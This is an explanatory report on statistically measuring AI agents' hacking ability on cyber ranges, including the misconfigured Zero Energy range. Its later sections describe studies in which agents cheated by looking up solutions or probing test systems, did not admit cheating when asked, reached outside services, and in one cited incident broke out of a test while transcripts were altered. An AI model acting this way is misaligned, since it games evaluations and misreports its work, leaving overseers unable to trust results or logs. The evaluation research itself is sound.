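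Noticing an exposed system that nobody mentioned is a hacking skill, and the two strong agents have it. The deployed range therefore does separate agents with an ability of 2 from agents with an ability of 1. But it is a mistake to claim that the strong agents have beaten a range with a difficulty of 4.

### How other tasks dilute the error

An agent usually has results on other tasks, which limit how far one faulty range can move the agent's estimated ability. The fit matches the predicted number of successes to the observed number, so extra successes on the faulty range raise the estimate. But a higher estimate also raises the predicted number of successes on the other tasks, which soon exceeds the number the agent achieved.

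How strongly a task resists depends on its information, which for the 1PL model is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is also the rate at which the predicted success rate changes as the ability estimate changes. For n runs on the faulty range, the inflation is roughly

inflation ≈ n(p′ − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

Here p′ is the agent's real success rate on the faulty range, and p is the rate the designed difficulty predicts. The Σ sums the information from every run on every task, including the faulty range.

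Suppose the agent with an ability of 2 makes 10 runs on the faulty range and one attempt at each of 30 tasks with a difficulty of 2. The range produces 7.3 successes, 6.1 more than the 1.2 expected without the fault. The 30 tasks contribute 0.25 units of information each, or 7.5 in all, and the range contributes about 1.0, for a total of 8.5. Dividing the 6.1 extra successes by this total shows that the ability estimate is inflated by about 0.7 logits, compared with 3 when the estimate uses the range alone.

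For a small fault, the formula for the inflation reduces to δ − δ′ multiplied by the range's share of the total information. This simpler rule underestimates the inflation for a fault as large as this one. The range's share is 12%, so the rule gives an inflation of only 0.4.

The kind of task matters as much as the number. The following table shows the ability that an exact fit would give, with 10 runs on the faulty range and one attempt at each other task, assuming that the agent succeeds exactly as often as its true ability of 2 predicts:

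| Other tasks | Estimated ability | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 easy tasks (δ = −1) | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 hard tasks (δ = 5) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 well-matched tasks (δ = 2) | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 300 well-matched tasks (δ = 2) | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Easy tasks barely correct the inflated estimate, because the agent solves 95% of them and an agent with an ability of 4.4 would solve nearly all of them. Hard tasks correct it more, even though they carry the same information at the agent's true ability, because an agent with an ability of 4.4 would solve about a third of them and this one solves only 5%. A frontier agent tested on one new range and a collection of old benchmarks that it has nearly saturated is in a similar situation to the second row. Above a certain level, its ability estimate would depend almost entirely on the new range, including any fault in that range.

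Repeating the faulty test inflates the estimate further. With 100 runs on the range instead of 10, the inflation rises from 0.7 to 2.4 logits, because the runs count as 100 separate pieces of evidence, even though they all share the same fault, and outweigh the 30 well-matched tasks. A hierarchical model that groups runs by task and allows each agent to do unexpectedly well or badly on a whole task would limit the inflation.

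If evaluators score each step of a range separately and a fault lets the agent skip the first few, they should leave the scores for those steps blank, as they would for the later steps of a run that ended early. Recording the skipped steps as successes would credit the agent with work it never did.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK institute had this problem with its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The builders also did threat modelling, listing the ways an attacker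 might get in and planning a defence against each.

In its earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for agents to find. The new range had stronger security controls and no planted route, AISI explains, so an agent had to discover any way through for itself. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off:

| Model | Runs solved | True success rate is at least (95% confidence) | θ − δ′ is at least | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
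|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 1.3 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 76% | 1.2 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | | |

The bounds come from the method described earlier for unbroken records (0.78¹² is about 0.05). They use δ′ because the agents attacked the range as deployed.

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the attack ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, so leaving that run out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would lower the model's bound from 76% to 66%.

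Neither Astra model failed a completed run on this range, so their success rates don't show which is better. GPT-6.2 Astra did better by median time and cost, taking about a third as long as the other model and costing about 40% as much. The run cited in headlines, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, was its fastest of twelve.

AISI was also struck by how the Astra models got through. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. This behavior is evidence of ability that does not depend on the range's difficulty, though a published success rate cannot measure it.

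### What the setup error gave away

The misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Although the models had no login credentials, AISI considers that they effectively began from "assumed compromise", where security testers skip the break-in and start as if an attacker already had a foothold.

A free foothold removes one stage of the attack and leaves the others as hard as before. The change in difficulty therefore varies between agents, unlike the constant 3 logits in the first example. Suppose a range has two stages, breaking in (δ = 3) and taking over the internal network (δ = 1), and an agent must pass both:

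| Agent's ability | Success from outside | Success from a foothold | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 27% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 73% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 87% | 98% | 2.1 |

The weakest agent gains the most in log-odds, because breaking in was its biggest obstacle. The foothold narrows the gap between the first two agents from 2.9 logits to 2.0. Treating the foothold as a constant reduction in difficulty is still a decent approximation for agents of similar ability.

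The foothold also shortens the solve times. If breaking in had added 10 hours to each Astra model's time, the median would have been about 25 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 53 hours for GPT-6 Astra, making GPT-6.2 Astra about 2.1 times as fast instead of 2.8 times.

It is hard to tell how much the foothold helped the Astra models on Zero Energy, because they succeeded in every attempt. Starting from inside, an agent that would have broken in easily would score 12 out of 12, and so would an agent that could never have broken in.

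### The gap between Astra and Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range, at least in the state Sol encountered, was hard enough to stop a capable model. Without them, the 23 successes in 23 completed runs could have come from a range that almost any agent could solve. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The size of the gap depends on how many times Sol tried. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls Sol the control model and reports that it failed every test, without giving the number. The table shows what different numbers of failures would establish, if Sol attacked the same faulty range as GPT-6.2 Astra. The bounds are cautious, since each model's success rate has its own 97.5% bound so that both hold together with 95% confidence:

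| Sol's attempts, all failed | Sol's true success rate is at most | GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 0.1 logits |
| 6 | 46% | 1.2 logits |
| 12 | 26% | 2.0 logits |

Twelve failures would put GPT-6.2 Astra at least 2 logits (about 350 points on CAISI's scale) ahead. With three failures, the two models could still be nearly level.

It also matters whether Sol had the same extra access. EconoTimes writes that the error gave "the models" access beyond the intended boundary, which seems to include Sol, and a control model would normally run under the same conditions as the others. But it adds that "neither model" obtained login credentials, which suggests it meant only the two Astra models. Thesis9 also attributes the extra access to "the models" without naming them.

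If Sol did have the head start, then every agent met the fault, and the comparison stands. The result would even be rather strong, because Sol failed despite starting inside the network, which helps a weaker agent most. The Astra models would then be clearly better than Sol at taking over a well-defended network from a foothold, but this would not show that they could get into such a network from outside.

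If Sol instead faced the range as AISI designed it, Sol and the Astra models were tested on different targets, and the Astra models' apparent lead would include the value of their head start. With 12 failures by Sol and a head start worth 3 logits, the lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's lead would fall from 2 logits to −1, so the results would not establish which model was stronger.

Other tests make it very unlikely that Sol is the stronger model. GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by between 0.5 and 1.8 logits on four of the five kinds of hacking test compared in the previous section, and GPT-6.2 Astra was faster than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy itself. Easier tasks are less useful for measuring the gap because both models score near the maximum. On Irregular's short network-attack challenges, for example, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%. Zero Energy would be useful mainly for measuring how far ahead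 Astra is on a hardened network, which requires knowing what defenses Sol faced.

### Comparison with The Last Ones

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, gives some idea of how quickly agents have improved. It has about 20 hosts across four subnets (separate sections of a network), and its 32 steps follow a route that the designers planted. UK AISI and CAISI list several ways it is easier than a real network. It has no human defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert.

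Even so, no model released up to February 2026 had finished it in UK AISI's tests, and the best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps. Full solves followed within months:

| Model | Runs solved | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | −0.8 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | −2.2 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026) gives the first three figures, and the Kimi K3 assessment gives the last. By July, four publicly released closed models had solved the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

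With only ten runs, the newer Mythos Preview is 1.3 logits ahead of the earlier version, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.9, so chance could explain it. Average progress is more informative here because it counts partial success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Those averages separate Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2 more clearly than a single complete solve could.

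Thesis9 reports that AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but says it cannot put a precise number on the difference. Measuring the difference in difficulty between two ranges requires an agent that solves each one only some of the time, but the Astra models always solved Zero Energy and Sol never did.

If an agent never solves one of two ranges, its results may still set a lower bound on how much harder that range is. Suppose an agent had solved The Last Ones in 7 of 10 runs and Zero Energy in none of 12. Its log-odds would be about 0.8 on the first range and at most −1.3 on the second, so Zero Energy would be at least 2.1 logits harder. That bound doesn't allow for chance in the 7 out of 10, and the runs would set no upper limit. Testing an agent between Sol and GPT-6 Astra in ability, which solved Zero Energy some of the time, would help much more in estimating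 the difference than further runs with either of them.

The measured difference would also apply to Zero Energy with its setup error. The error happens to make the comparison with The Last Ones more even in one respect. UK AISI and CAISI describe their ranges as attacks that begin "at the point of initial network access", so agents on The Last Ones also start inside the network, though by design. Both sets of results are mainly about what an agent can do once it is in. The large remaining difference is that The Last Ones has a planted route and weak defences, and Zero Energy has neither. Progress from the first to the second in about seven months is impressive even if we ignore breaking in.

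### Separate starting points

AISI plans to fix the problem in the next version of Zero Energy by testing the agent from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold. In the 1PL model, this replaces one range of uncertain difficulty with two tasks, each with its own δ.

The two success rates together indicate how hard it is to break in. An agent that starts outside has to get in and then take over the network, so

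success from outside = chance of breaking in × success from a foothold

If GPT-6.2 Astra again solved 12 of 12 runs from the foothold but only 4 of 12 from outside, its estimated chance of breaking in would be about 33%. With so few runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 10% to 65%. The agent's ability would be at least 1.3 logits above the difficulty of the inside task and about 0.7 below that of the outside task, so the foothold would lower the difficulty by roughly 2 logits or more.

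The multiplication assumes that an agent which breaks in ends up in the same position as one that starts with the foothold. It might be better off, for instance if it captured an administrator's password on the way in, or worse off because it has already used part of its budget. AISI could reduce the budget problem by giving the agent a fresh budget once it gets inside, but the outside test would then no longer measure a whole attack under one limit.

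Comparing the two rates would also help catch another setup error. The outside task should be harder, so if agents did equally well from both positions, either breaking in would be very easy or the supposed outside position would have some internal access. Agents that succeed every time from both positions would again hide any difference in difficulty, so the check works best with an agent of middling ability. It would be wise to include Sol or a slightly better model, and to give every model both tests on the same build of the range.

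### A floor, not a ceiling

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than the test revealed. The perfect records support "not a ceiling", since they put no upper bound on θ. The agents also worked without internet access, so they could not download tools as a real attacker might.

Whether the results are a floor depends on the target. For a network like the deployed Zero Energy, attacked from a foothold, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is very probably at least 78%. For the range as designed, the lower bound on θ − δ is 1.3 minus the value of the head start:

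| Value of the head start (δ − δ′) | GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the designed range is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 logits | 78% |
| 1 logit | 56% |
| 2 logits | 32% |
| 3 logits | 15% |
| 5 logits | 2% |

If a strong agent would have broken in quickly without the head start, the lower bound on its success rate hardly changes. If breaking in was the main obstacle, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a success rate near zero for attacks from outside. The true rate could still be high, but the test provides no useful lower bound for such attacks until somebody measures how much the head start helped.

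The result is also not a lower bound on the agent's success against real companies. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. An agent whose activity is easy to detect could succeed in every run on the range and be caught in the first hour on a monitored network. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it lacked some of the obstacles and some of the ways in that real networks have.

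The starting position matters for how OpenAI classifies the models. Critical is the highest level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach this level. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out "end-to-end", given only a broad goal. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly under the second definition.

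The range results support most of that definition. The target had real defences, nobody had planted a route, and the models worked out their own attack without human help. The results fall short on "end-to-end" because the models started with access to internal systems, and gaining that access may be the hardest part of attacking a hardened company. Real attackers often get in by other means, such as a phishing email or a stolen laptop, and would need the agent only for the rest. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it involves a person and an agent working together, and the definition covers what the model can do when given only a goal.

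Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra adds to the doubt. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may not conflict with AISI's finding, since the two organisations tested different systems and may mean different things by "hardened". The findings would also be consistent if Zero Energy was solvable only because of the free foothold, which the planned test from outside the network could show.

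## Finding faulty tasks and illegitimate solves

A faulty task can show up in the response matrix, for example when a weak agent solves a task that nearly every stronger agent fails. An illegitimate solve usually looks like any other success in the matrix, but the transcript of the run may show how the agent got the flag. Evaluators therefore need to check both the matrix and the transcripts.

### Surprising results

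Once analysts have fitted a 1PL model, they can compare every result with its prediction. The standardised residual measures how surprising one result is:

z = (x − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Here x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the predicted chance of success. Suppose a weak agent has a 2% chance of solving a task and solves it. The residual is 0.98 / √(0.02 × 0.98), or 7. If the agent fails, as expected, the residual is only −0.14.

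A residual of 7 is a good reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. A matrix with 20 agents and 300 tasks has 6,000 cells. If the predicted chance of success is 2% in 1,000 of them, about 20 of those will be successes by luck alone. A fault is more likely when the unexpected successes are concentrated on one task or one agent.

Mean-square fit measures this. To check a task, the analyst averages the squared residuals of all N agents that attempted it, or uses a weighted version that gives less influence to results that were nearly certain in advance:

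unweighted mean square (outfit) = Σz² / N

weighted mean square (infit) = Σ(x − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

The outfit and infit should both be close to 1 if the model is right. Suppose ten strong agents each have a 50% chance of solving a task and ten weak agents each have a 2% chance. Each strong agent adds exactly 1 to the sum of squared residuals, whether it succeeds or fails. If one weak agent solves the task, it adds 49, and the other nine add almost nothing. The outfit is then about 3.0 and the infit about 1.3. A common rule of thumb is to investigate values above 1.5, so only the outfit would flag this task. The outfit is more sensitive to a single unlikely success, but it also gives more false alarms. Even if the model is right, at least one of the ten weak agents would solve the task by chance 18% of the time.

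Averaging over an agent's tasks, instead of over agents, checks whether that agent's results fit the model. Suppose an agent solves only one of the three example tasks from earlier, whose difficulties are −1, 1 and 3. The 1PL model puts its ability close to 0 whichever task it solved, but its unweighted mean square is about 0.3 if it solved the easy task and 7.7 if it solved the hard one. An agent that had memorised or looked up the hard task's solution would produce the higher value, and so would one with an unusual specialty.

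### Tasks that stronger agents fail

On some tasks, stronger agents do worse than weaker ones. A 2PL fit gives such a task negative discrimination. In question-and-answer benchmarks, the usual cause is a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects good answers. In a cyber test, the cause could also be a fragile service that crashes when an agent explores it thoroughly, or a safety filter that is stricter on the newest models.

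Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a method for finding bad questions. Most benchmarks report a total or average score. If that score captures all the information the results contain about ability, the Rasch model must hold. Under that model, the chance of success on every question rises with ability, so no two questions should be negatively correlated, and each should correlate positively with the total score. An expert then reviews the questions that break these rules.

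The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, safety and other subjects, using results from 40 to 91 language models on each. Experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 bad questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed. One asked for a price in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

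Invalid questions can seriously distort a ranking. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after a revision removed the invalid questions, which were about 5% of the total.

The method is harder to use on cyber suites, which test fewer agents. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 language models, from at least ten organisations because models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose a sound task has a true correlation of 0.3 with the total score. With 70 agents, the measured correlation would be negative by chance less than 1% of the time. With 18 agents, as in SecProbe, this would happen about 11% of the time, so the method would wrongly flag more than 30 tasks in a suite of 300 such tasks.

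A sound task can also have a negative correlation if it needs a different skill from the rest. In the earlier example of a suite of mostly web tasks, the reverse-engineering tasks were easiest for the agent with the lowest total. The expert review matters because removing these tasks would make the suite look more consistent but measure less of what hacking involves.

### Comparing builds and starting positions

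Differential item functioning means that a task is easier for one group of solvers than for another group of equal ability. Exam boards test for it to find questions that are unfair to some pupils. Cyber evaluators can use the same test to check whether two groups of agents really faced the same target.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares results on English benchmarks and their translations. It takes the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages and uses them as anchors to put both versions on one 1PL scale. Any other question whose difficulty still differs between languages may have a problem specific to one of them.

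To compare an old and a new build of a range, evaluators would first estimate the range's difficulty separately from the agents that attacked each build. They would link the two estimates through other tasks that both groups attempted. Finally, they would divide the difference in difficulty by its standard error:

z = (δ̂_new − δ̂_old) / √(s²_new + s²_old)

Here s is the standard error of each difficulty estimate. With ten agents in each group and one run per agent, s is at least 0.63, so the standard error of the difference is at least 0.89. A fault that made the new build 3 logits easier would give a z of about −3.4, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A 1-logit fault would give a z of only about −1.1. For that smaller fault to give a z of −2, the evaluators would need at least 32 agents in each group.

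Running one agent repeatedly on both builds is much cheaper, because its ability cancels out. In the three-logit example, the agent's success rate rose from 12% to 73%. With 20 runs of that agent on each build, the standard error of the difference is about 0.85 logits, roughly as precise as testing ten different agents on each. But the result might be specific to that agent.

The test can also help detect differences in starting position. If every agent was supposed to start outside the network but the range was easier for one group than for another of equal ability, some agents may have started with extra access. The test requires both groups to have some successes and some failures. We can't tell from AISI's results on Zero Energy whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access as the Astra models, because Sol never solved the range and the Astra models always did.

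Anchor tasks must be the same in every build. If a setup error gives a whole suite internet access, the anchors become easier along with the other tasks. Agents tested after the error then look more capable, and no single task stands out. It is safer to choose anchors whose files and settings engineers have confirmed to be identical across builds than those with the most stable results.

Evaluators could also compare groups of models from different developers. A task that is unusually easy for one developer's models may have been in their training data. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the systematic use of such comparisons across model families as "still nascent".

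### Faults the statistics miss

A fault that helps every agent equally doesn't show up in the residuals. The fit gives the task a lower difficulty and predicts the results well, so the task looks easy. Comparing builds doesn't reveal the fault either if it was there from the start.

This may have happened on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. CAISI looked for runs in which an agent had crashed or altered the target without using the intended flaw, and found that several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that multiple models had exploited. Fitting those results would make the tasks look like easy exercises in exploiting known flaws.

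Evaluators can catch a shared fault only if they have a difficulty estimate from another source. Suppose they fix a range's difficulty at the designers' value of 4, and an agent of ability 2 succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. For n runs, each with a predicted success probability of p, the residual is the number of successes minus np, divided by √(np(1 − p)). Here it is about 5.7, which is a strong warning.

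A fault that only the strongest agents can use is just as hard to see. In the earlier example, agents with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 succeeded on the faulty range 2%, 5%, 73% and 88% of the time. If we fit a single difficulty to these rates and assume ten runs per agent, the largest of the four residuals is only about 1.7 in absolute value. For single runs, the unweighted mean square averages about 0.6. A value below 1 means the results vary less than the model predicts, and analysts usually worry much less about low values than high ones. A search for negative discrimination would not flag this task either.

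### Checking the runs themselves

Transcripts can reveal what the statistics miss. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode examined 1,518 transcripts. They ran 22 language models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench, which come from human CTF competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Every agent had the same scaffold, a command line and web search, and up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task.

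Each agent attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no instructions about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the flag or solution elsewhere. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions. It also warned that the evaluators were monitoring the run and would fail any agent that took one of those actions.

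Kouremetis and colleagues checked whether agents took shortcuts by searching the web for a published solution or by looking for the answer in the files and systems that run the test. Researching a general technique did not count as a shortcut. A language model first judged every transcript, and a simple program then searched for suspicious patterns. The program helped because the model tended to miss evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Where the two disagreed, the model judged the transcript again, and a person settled the remaining cases.

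The researchers excluded 23 runs in which Grok 4.20, under the standard prompt, mostly stopped without attempting anything. These are the results for the other 1,495:

| Prompt | Passes | Legitimate solves | Share of passes that involved cheating | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 of 506 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 204 of 483 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 14.7% | 18.6% |
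| Severe | 185 of 506 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Under the baseline prompt, 21 of the 22 models attempted to cheat. On average, agents passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. If we hold the tasks' difficulty fixed and treat them as equally hard, these rates correspond to log-odds of −0.34 and −1.04, so counting every pass would inflate the average agent's ability by about 0.7 logits, or 120 points on CAISI's scale. The inflation varied widely between agents. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two legitimately, a difference of 2.1 logits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro legitimately solved nine of the ten tasks it passed.

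"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of the baseline runs, because the agents had a search tool and weren't told not to use it to find solutions. Their intention doesn't matter for measuring ability, but the 37.1% probably still overstates the share of unearned passes somewhat. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained a prohibited action, whether or not that action produced the answer. A pass would therefore count as cheated even if the agent searched for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the task itself.

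Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating, and legitimate solves rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, perhaps because agents that would have looked up the answer attempted the task instead. The prompts worked better against web searches than against probing the test's own systems. Between the baseline and severe prompts, the number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but the number with probing rose from 15 to 20, and seven models probed only under the severe prompt.

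Kouremetis (2026), in a blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, says four models showed "backfire effects", where a prompt increased cheating. The full paper is more cautious. Each agent attempted each task only once per prompt, and the researchers estimate that an agent's total could differ by about four tasks out of 23 between identical runs. The increases in cheated passes were smaller than this difference.

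### Why earlier audits found so little

In two earlier audits of Cybench, cheating looked rare. CAISI reported in late 2025 that agents had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report that an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

These percentages have different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while Stein and Brown's group divided only by passes. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 37.1% of its baseline passes but 15.4% of all its baseline runs. With matching denominators, Dreadnode still found cheating at about 50 times CAISI's rate and 11 times the rate of Stein and Brown's group.

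Differences in the agents and their tools probably explain much of the remaining gap. CAISI's logs came from older models, many of which may have been unable to find a solution online. CAISI identified four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Those agents had to reach the web through the command line or their own Python code, whereas Dreadnode's agents had a ready-made search tool. CAISI also found many more failed attempts than successful ones. Every model in its logs tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

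The gap also depends on how each audit defined cheating. Stein and Brown's group looked for agents that had found a published solution or tampered with the tests. Dreadnode counted any search for the name of the competition or challenge, even if nothing came of it, and also counted probing. We can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains without rerunning one audit's methods on another's transcripts.

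AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that attempts are common. AISI used a language model to monitor agents on its own cyber tasks and found that every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. In Dreadnode's tests, the same model attempted to cheat on 57% of tasks under the baseline prompt, 30% under the standard prompt and 9% under the severe prompt. A model's cheating rate evidently varies between evaluations and prompts, so an audit of one evaluation is a poor guide to the rate in another.

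Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, conclude that evaluators must review the transcripts of every evaluation. The makers of a benchmark can keep its answers out of training data, but they cannot guarantee that no agent will find an answer when someone else runs the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues also do not count an instruction not to cheat as a safeguard, because it works only if the system under test cooperates.

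A small sample of transcripts can easily miss successful cheating if it is rare. If 0.3% of transcripts contain it, a random sample of 100 would include no cases 74% of the time. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to help search the full set. But these tools miss some cheating and flag some runs that contain none, so *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats their flags only as leads until a person has confirmed them.

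Evaluators cannot rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In the worst case, the transcript itself is unreliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a cyber test and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Evaluators therefore also need logs that the agent cannot access.

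### Scoring an illegitimate pass

Once reviewers have found an illegitimate pass, someone has to decide how to record it in the response matrix. This choice can affect the result more than any other step in the analysis. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It reported the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent completes half the time. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

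Scoring the pass as a failure is METR's standard method and the basis of Dreadnode's legitimate solve rate. It assumes the agent would have failed without the shortcut. That is reasonable if agents cheat only when they are stuck, but some look for a shortcut before they have seriously tried the task, and the ability estimate is then too low.

Leaving the cell blank assumes that, among tasks of equal difficulty, the agent was as likely to cheat on those it could have solved as on those it couldn't. If it cheated mostly when stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that went well, and the estimate is too high. Blank cells also make the estimate less certain. METR, for example, lost all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most useful.

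Claude Opus 4.8's results in the Dreadnode study show how far apart the methods can be. Under the baseline prompt it passed 19 of 23 tasks, 11 of them with cheating, and it also cheated in four runs that failed. Treating the tasks as equally difficult gives these estimates:

| Treatment of the baseline runs | Successes counted | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated passes count as successes | 19 of 23 | 1.6 |
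| Cheated passes count as failures | 8 of 23 | −0.6 |
| Cheated passes left out | 8 of 12 | 0.7 |
| All runs with cheating left out | 8 of 8 | at least 0.8 |

Under the standard prompt, the same model solved 20 of the 23 tasks legitimately, which corresponds to 1.9 logits, so it could evidently solve most of the tasks on which it had cheated. Scoring the cheated passes as failures gave an estimate 2.5 logits lower than its performance when told to play fair. The 12-task gap is far larger than the four or so tasks that Kouremetis and colleagues would expect by chance, though the standard-prompt runs could include some memorised solutions.

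Evaluators can also treat the task with the shortcut available as a separate task with its own difficulty. This suits a fault that was present for a known batch of runs, such as a file with the answer that was left on the target until somebody deleted it. All the runs from that batch belong in the new task's column, including those in which the agent failed or never found the file. If analysts move only the illegitimate passes, the column contains only successes, so the task has no finite difficulty and the moved runs add no more information about ability than blank cells would.

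Using a separate column still means assuming that the same ability determines success with and without the shortcut. This is doubtful, because finding a leaked answer depends partly on whether the agent looks for one. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many tasks a model solved legitimately and how often it tried to cheat, and AISI found no clear trend with capability either.

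The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the agent again. If that costs too much, as it may on a large range, scoring illegitimate passes as failures is sensible for a claim that an agent has at least a given level of ability. It is a bad choice for a claim that an agent is not dangerous, because an agent that cheated may have been able to solve the task legitimately.

### Checks before the test

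Some faults are easier to find before any agent runs. In a reference solution, a script or a human expert carries out the intended attack on the deployed target. If the attack fails, the task may be impossible. AISI describes a cyber task that it had accidentally misconfigured so that no agent could solve it. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. A reference solution would probably have exposed the fault beforehand, as it would for many of the broken NYU CTF Bench problems described earlier. A reference solution cannot show that a target is too easy, because the intended attack may still work on a range with an extra way in.

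Evaluators can check for the opposite fault by running a trivial agent, which might do nothing, submit a fixed answer or use only crude methods such as flooding a server with traffic. It should never pass, so any success points to a lenient grader or an unprotected target. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question, scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark graded by a language model. On a cyber range, a trivial agent would reveal an answer that any visitor can read, but it would miss a weakness that takes skill to find.

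Finally, evaluators can compare the deployed system with its design. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits 34 tools from four agent benchmarks, including tools for customer service and medical records, by comparing what each tool is supposed to change with what it changes when it runs. Evaluators can run a similar check on a cyber range by logging in at the agent's starting position, listing every machine, service and account within reach, and comparing the list with the plan. If there is a router fault like the one on Zero Energy, the list should include an internal system that the agent was not meant to reach. The check should also confirm whether the agent can reach the internet.

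Engineers need to repeat these checks whenever they rebuild the range, and to record which build each run used.

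## Where difficulty data come from

Evaluators need an independent difficulty estimate to catch a shared fault. They can get one from earlier agents, human competitions, expert ratings or the task's own description. Each estimate applies to one particular version of a target and may be wrong for the version engineers later deploy.

### Results from earlier agents

Results from earlier agents are the easiest data to use, because fitting a one-parameter logistic (1PL) model converts them directly into task difficulties. Stanford's AIMS Lab collects response matrices from AI benchmarks. Its *Cybench* matrix covers the benchmark's 40 tasks and eight models from 2024, and each cell holds the share of a task's subtasks that the model completed. Average scores range from 7% for Llama 3 70B to 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

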